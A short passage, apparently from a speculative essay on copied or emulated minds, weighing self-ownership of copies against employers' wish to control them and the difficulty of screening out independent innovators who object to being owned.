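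Self-ownership answers part of this objection, because nobody else would own the copy. But employers and governments would lose much of the control they would want over the innovators. The objection is harder to assess for compliant workers, because they may say they are content, but their employer chose them partly because they would say so. An independent innovator is much more likely to object to being owned, and the firm couldn't easily screen out innovators who object without also selecting against the independence it wanted.
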